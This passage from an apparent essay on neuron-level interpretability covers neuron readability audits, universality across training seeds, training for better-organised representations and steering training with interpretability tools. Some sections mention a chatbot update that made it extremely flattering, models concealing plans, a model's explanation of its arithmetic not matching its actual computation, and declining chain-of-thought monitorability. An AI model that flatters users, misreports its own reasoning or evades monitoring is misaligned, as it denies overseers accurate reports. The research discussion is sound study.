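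Colin's result doesn't refute Cammarata, who needed six years to see the V in a set of pictures he knew well. A neuron may have a single meaning that most people can't recognise from a few images. But then "readable" means readable to a specialist with good tools. That is a weaker claim than the word suggests, and less useful to someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application.

### Readable this time, different next time

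None of these audits shows that a second training run would produce the same neurons. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text, they found the most correlated match for each neuron in the other models, and counted the neuron as universal if the correlation was much higher than a randomly rotated baseline. Only 1–5% of neurons passed, depending on the model, and those usually had clear meanings.

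The GPT-2 models in that study were smaller than GPT-2 XL, so the comparison with the 2026 audit is rough. Still, the large gap between 1–5% and about 70% suggests that most readable neurons have no close counterpart in another training run. This agrees with the tiny advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for models' own axes over rotated ones. Two networks could both be readable and still divide concepts among their neurons differently.

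In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons had already learned. If this holds widely, neuron labels could remain usable after fine-tuning, even though they are useless for a model trained from a new seed. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

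### What Nanda and others dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata answers that when people call a neuron polysemantic, the label often reflects their own view more than the neuron itself. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he would treat them as a single group, since the network presumably treats them as similar. But that similarity is what he needs to prove. Superposition can also put meanings in the same neuron because they interfere little with each other, so sharing a neuron doesn't show that the network treats them as similar. Tracing how later neurons use the signal can show this, which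 is a good reason to prefer the November paper's evidence to the essay's.

Nanda also doubts that people could guarantee that their picture is complete. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so checking each neuron separately leaves almost all possible interactions unchecked. Some neurons are not fully understood even individually. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and twice as many poles, and nobody yet understands 2–4% of those poles, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

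One reply is that networks don't use most combinations, and that the ones they do use seem to make sense. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is encouraging for ordinary knowledge, but less so for a plan that a model has some reason to conceal, or for a tendency like the chess program's early queen moves, which no single part of the program contains.

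*I Can See Everything* quotes a bolder reply from Cammarata. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where each answer constrains the ones that cross it, so a nearly complete map of a network may be easier to make than a reliable map of the one part people worry about. He expects "deception" to turn out to be many smaller mechanisms, visible only to someone who already understands the mechanisms around them. He calls his strongest claim, that such maps might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. Crosswords do get easier as they fill up, but solvers know in advance that every square belongs to a word, and nobody knows whether the parts of a network fit together in a comparable way.

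Practical tests so far support a modest view. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found similar results for dictionary entries. But the neurons needed no training or labels, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

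Reactions elsewhere were more excited. One OpenAI employee predicted that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, though several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which describes how much safer AI could become if researchers could read and adjust a model's internals, warns that Cammarata may be right about his finding and wrong about what it means. It seems best to leave the larger claims open until people outside Goodfire have repeated the audits with a fixed standard.

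### If the claim holds, and if it fails

If most neurons are readable, developers don't need to redesign networks to get units with meanings. Readable neurons alone would hardly justify the extra computation that OpenAI's sparse models need, although sparse weights might still be worth having for smaller circuits. Most of the remaining work would be describing neurons and checking the descriptions, which AI agents can do in bulk. Each new training run would need its own labels, and some would be very specific. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. People listing concepts in advance for a bottleneck model probably wouldn't think to include that one.

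Architecture would still matter under this outcome, because the repaired InceptionV1's design made it readable. Developers choosing between two equally accurate designs could pick the more readable one and give up little.

The claim could also fail in part. Perhaps the labels fit strong activations but miss much of what weak ones do, or a stricter standard lowers the 90% to about half. Neuron labels would then be useful for exploring a model but unsafe as a basis for guarantees. The case for sparse training, dictionaries and concept layers would be about as strong as it was in September 2026, and those methods would still have all their drawbacks. The InceptionV1 result would still be worth repeating on language models, because ordinary changes to an architecture are much easier than forcing almost every weight to zero and are the obvious thing to try first.

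## After 2026: how training, testing and incentives would have to change

To go beyond choosing a readable architecture, a laboratory would have to change its training data, its loss function, which results it reports and what it checks after fine-tuning. Researchers already do some of this, mostly with small models.

### What a laboratory would do differently

The laboratory would label part of its training data with concepts so that training could match particular units to them. Koh and colleagues used labels from people, and De Santis and colleagues used labels from GPT-4.1. If text cost as much to label as De Santis and colleagues' images, checking a billion passages for 1,000 concepts would cost about $160 million. A laboratory would probably have GPT-4.1 label a sample and then train a small classifier to label the rest, which would add the classifier's mistakes to GPT-4.1's.

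Choosing the concepts is harder, because nobody has a complete list for general text. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggest a way to avoid naming them. A language model could identify examples that belong together, such as word problems that need the same arithmetic, and training could penalise the network for representing those examples differently. They haven't yet tried this.

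Such a penalty would be one way to add readability to the loss. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes another. Lai and Heimersheim (2025) trained a small transformer together with sparse autoencoders so that a few dictionary entries could rebuild its activations, and the transformer's own loss improved slightly. Developers still penalise large weights far more often than any property of activations. Sheppard and colleagues think one reason is that no general theory explained why activations deserved special attention. Developers also have reason to be careful, since Leavitt and Morcos lowered accuracy whenever they pushed units to specialise in one class.

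Laboratories already run scaling studies, training models of several sizes and using the trend in loss to predict how well a larger one will perform. They could plot readability on the same chart. Gao and colleagues did this with circuit size. For wider use, laboratories would need to agree on a measure. The share of readable neurons in GPT-2 XL depended heavily on the test, so curves from two laboratories would be of little use for comparison unless both had agreed on the test, the text and the labelling model in advance.

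After fine-tuning, the laboratory would check its labels again, as Morelli and colleagues did for CLIP and Shone and Dunlap did at Anthropic. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) calls this before-and-after comparison "model diffing", after the tool programmers use to list the lines changed between two versions of a file. Its example is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot extremely flattering. OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was off before the release, but they had no good way to trace that impression to a change in the model. Laboratories mainly lack people to do this work after every update. By the essay's rough estimate, fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full time.

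### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in human concepts comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually perform best, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress later levels off.

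His examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 although most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but later discarded those methods.

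Concept labels fit this pattern closely. The attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment are things people already knew about birds, and relying on them reduced accuracy. Sutton advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering structure and to leave out things such as space, objects and symmetries.

One reply is that a constraint on a network's form need not determine what the network learns. If each neuron is limited to a few connections, training still determines what the neuron detects. Sutton's own account is consistent with this, because he notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which still allows the patterns they detect to be learned in training.

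The reply works well for sparse weights and for limits on the number of active neurons, and badly for concept bottlenecks. But it doesn't answer Sutton's point about computation. OpenAI's sparse models need far more computation than dense models of similar ability, so a competitor with the same budget could train a much better dense model. Still, a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate model. Sutton's examples, such as computer chess, don't count against that choice because they are all about performance.

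### Chips, benchmarks and money

Much of the extra computation that sparse models need is due to the chips they run on. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could keep the field on transformers even if another kind of model would be better in the long run.

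*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, because writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet common, such as those designed for sparsity, helps create a market for them. But the sparsity that chips support is much milder and more regular than the kind OpenAI used. Nvidia's 2020 chips could run up to twice as fast when two out of every four neighbouring weights were zero. A manufacturer has little reason to design a chip for models like OpenAI's until someone wants to run them on a large scale, and few people will want to while they run so slowly.

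Benchmarks create a similar loop. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once researchers see a method as the best, more of them adopt and tune it, which improves its results further. Most benchmarks score only outputs, so readability gives a model no advantage. Zhou and colleagues' original and rotated AlexNets, for example, would have scored almost the same on a leaderboard, although the original had far more concept detectors.

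Some customers pay for explanations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that market. Amodei runs Anthropic, which hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in such industries and has invested in interpretability start-ups. People who use a chatbot to write emails have much less reason to pay extra for explanations. Public and charitable funders could therefore do the most good by paying for things that no single company profits from, such as a common readability test or repeated training runs with different seeds. Amodei thinks academics are well placed to do interpretability research because much of it doesn't need huge computing power, although training large readable models would.

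### Fractured and entangled representations

These incentives would change quickly if badly organised representations also made networks less capable. Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect they do. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they propose that ordinary gradient descent tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, the network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms. For example, a network might learn arithmetic once for calculus and again for physics, so learning a better way to add in calculus wouldn't improve its physics. In an entangled representation, mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues call the ideal alternative a unified factored representation, in which the network learns each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart.

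Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Users chose their favourites from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on the chosen networks, occasionally adding units. These networks are unusually easy to study because positions are their only inputs, so researchers can draw a unit's activation at every position as a picture and see everything the unit does.

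One of the evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network of the same architecture and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly. Many units in the evolved network were symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. But in the trained network, the two sides matched only at the output, and changing any one weight distorted the picture.

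A rotation could make well-organised units look messy, as in the dog and snow example. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at the trained network along its principal components and changed its weights in random directions, but the network still looked disordered.

The experiment can't show what happens in a large model. Each network learned a single picture, so the trained one didn't need to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might make a network unify the two sides, or just produce more fragments and a lower loss. People had also selected the evolved networks over many generations, and people tend to like symmetry.

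The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. In 2025 OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Separate mechanisms for the same skill would explain these failures, but so would a shortage of training examples. GPT-4's success is also ambiguous, because it might have merged the mechanisms or learned enough of them to handle both cases.

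Even if Kumar and colleagues are right, a fractured representation can still be readable. A network could have one neuron for addition in calculus and another for addition in physics, each with a clear meaning, and both would count as successes in Cammarata's audit. Sheppard and colleagues similarly say that interpretability researchers mostly describe representations without asking whether they are good.

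### Training networks to be better organised

Sheppard and colleagues tried to get better-organised networks from gradient descent. Alongside the main network, they train a second one to squeeze the main network's activations through a narrow layer and rebuild them. The main network then minimises

loss = task loss + λ × error in rebuilding its activations

so it does better if its activations follow simple, regular patterns. The second network learns only from the activations that it already rebuilds best. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them.

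They tested this on small transformers learning division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Such models often memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones. The table shows the median number of training steps, over eight seeds, before a model solved 99% of new problems.

| Second network | Applied to neurons | Applied to attention |
|---|---|---|
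| Learns from the most regular activations | 31,000 | 13,000 |
| Learns from all activations | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| Fixed at random values | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |

Even a random second network cut the number of steps by more than half, so some of the benefit probably comes from forcing the activations into a few dimensions, whether or not the second network has learned anything about them. Each step takes more computation because there are two networks to run. Another version of the method needed only 8,000 steps, but it requires a separate slot for every possible input, which is manageable for about 9,300 division problems but impossible for language. These figures don't measure whether people can interpret the units.

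Better organisation may also help a network keep what it knows during fine-tuning. Lehman and Stanley showed this with the function |x|, which they built by hand as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

They then fine-tuned the network using only positive values of x, repeatedly changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. If training adjusts one weight that multiplies the whole sum, the negative side also changes correctly, even though the training data doesn't include it. If training adjusts only the unit for positive x, the slopes of the two sides no longer match. The hand-built network forgot much less about the negative side than networks trained from scratch, as long as the slope changed in small steps. The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned it on an unrelated saw-tooth shape.

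Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. When they penalised differences between the left and right sides of the activations, later forgetting fell by 47%. Imposing top-bottom symmetry instead made forgetting worse. Someone therefore had to know which symmetry the picture had, and Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. A method that found the right regularities by itself would avoid this objection, but Lehman and Stanley say they have nothing ready for training frontier models.

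The architecture may also have to suit the task. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest. This reduced one picture-drawing network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it with more symmetrical, reusable features. Three standard methods of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture, and results got worse with more or fewer. The researchers scored each network by changing one weight at a time and counting how often an image model still recognised the picture. This test is generous because a weight that does almost nothing will pass.

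### Using interpretability to steer training

Developers could look at what each training example would teach a model and decide whether to allow it, instead of asking for regular activations in general. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes this. Developers now train a model, test it, change the data and try again, without seeing what the model learned from any one example.

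The essay illustrates the idea with a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two, the developer can use a sparse autoencoder to break down the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if the activations moved. For each dictionary entry, with activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the developer calculates

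average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Entries with large values are the ones the example would change most. The developer might then keep the changes to maths entries and reject the changes to pirate entries. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the network learns another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire reports that other algorithms work, but so far mostly for simple behaviours.

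Goodfire's view that the method doesn't conflict with the bitter lesson seems only partly right. As Goodfire argues, the network discovers its own concepts instead of having them written in by hand, and the method puts more computation into gradient descent. But a person, or a language model following written principles, decides which of those concepts the network may learn from each example.

A more serious objection is that optimising against a readout may make it less accurate. The readout is only a stand-in for the behaviour developers care about, so when training rewards a good reading, the behaviour may improve or the reading may stop tracking it. Softmax linear units may be a mild case of this, since they made neurons look cleaner but probably hid other features.

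Goodfire accepts that simple versions of its approach have this problem, and reports an experiment that seems to have avoided it. The company trained a model to make fewer false statements, using a readout from a frozen copy of the model as the reward. After billions of tokens of training, the readout could still detect false statements in the trained model. This result is encouraging, but it was reported by the company that did the work and covers only one behaviour.

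The same objection applies to safety testing. If developers use a tool to train a model, passing a test that uses the same tool is weak evidence that the model is safe. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a test before release. It acknowledges that tools based on the same assumptions may miss the same things. The labels can also go out of date during training, as many of AlexNet's did during fine-tuning.

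### Plans that leave training alone

Amodei wants better tools for interpreting ordinary models, which would not require developers to build the models differently. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that would show whether a finished model tends to deceive people or seek power. In 2025 he expected such a scan to exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In an early trial, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei thinks that it is too early to require scans by law, but that governments should make companies disclose how they test their models.

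The difficulty with this plan is knowing when a scan is complete. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, far more than Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the October 2026 audits hold up, they would help a great deal with this problem, because a model has a known number of neurons and an auditor can at least examine each one, though Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons would remain.

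Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a more modest plan in 2025, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a safety problem, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest method first, even if that is only training a linear probe or asking the model a question. Under this plan, readable units are worth the effort only when they beat simpler methods. In the team's test on harmful requests, dictionary entries did not beat them. The plan's weakness is that a task chosen in advance can measure only problems somebody has already thought of.

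The easiest approach is to read what models write. Current language models often work through a problem in words before they answer, and a person or another model can check this chain of thought for signs of harmful plans. This requires no dictionary or labels, and the text can describe a plan that would be very hard to piece together from single neurons. But the words may not match the model's actual calculation. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

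Chains of thought can also become less useful from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Readable neurons in ordinary networks could be just as fragile. If the October audits are right, these neurons are an unintended by-product of training, and a change made for some other reason could remove them without raising the loss. A laboratory that measured readability in every new model would at least notice if they disappeared.
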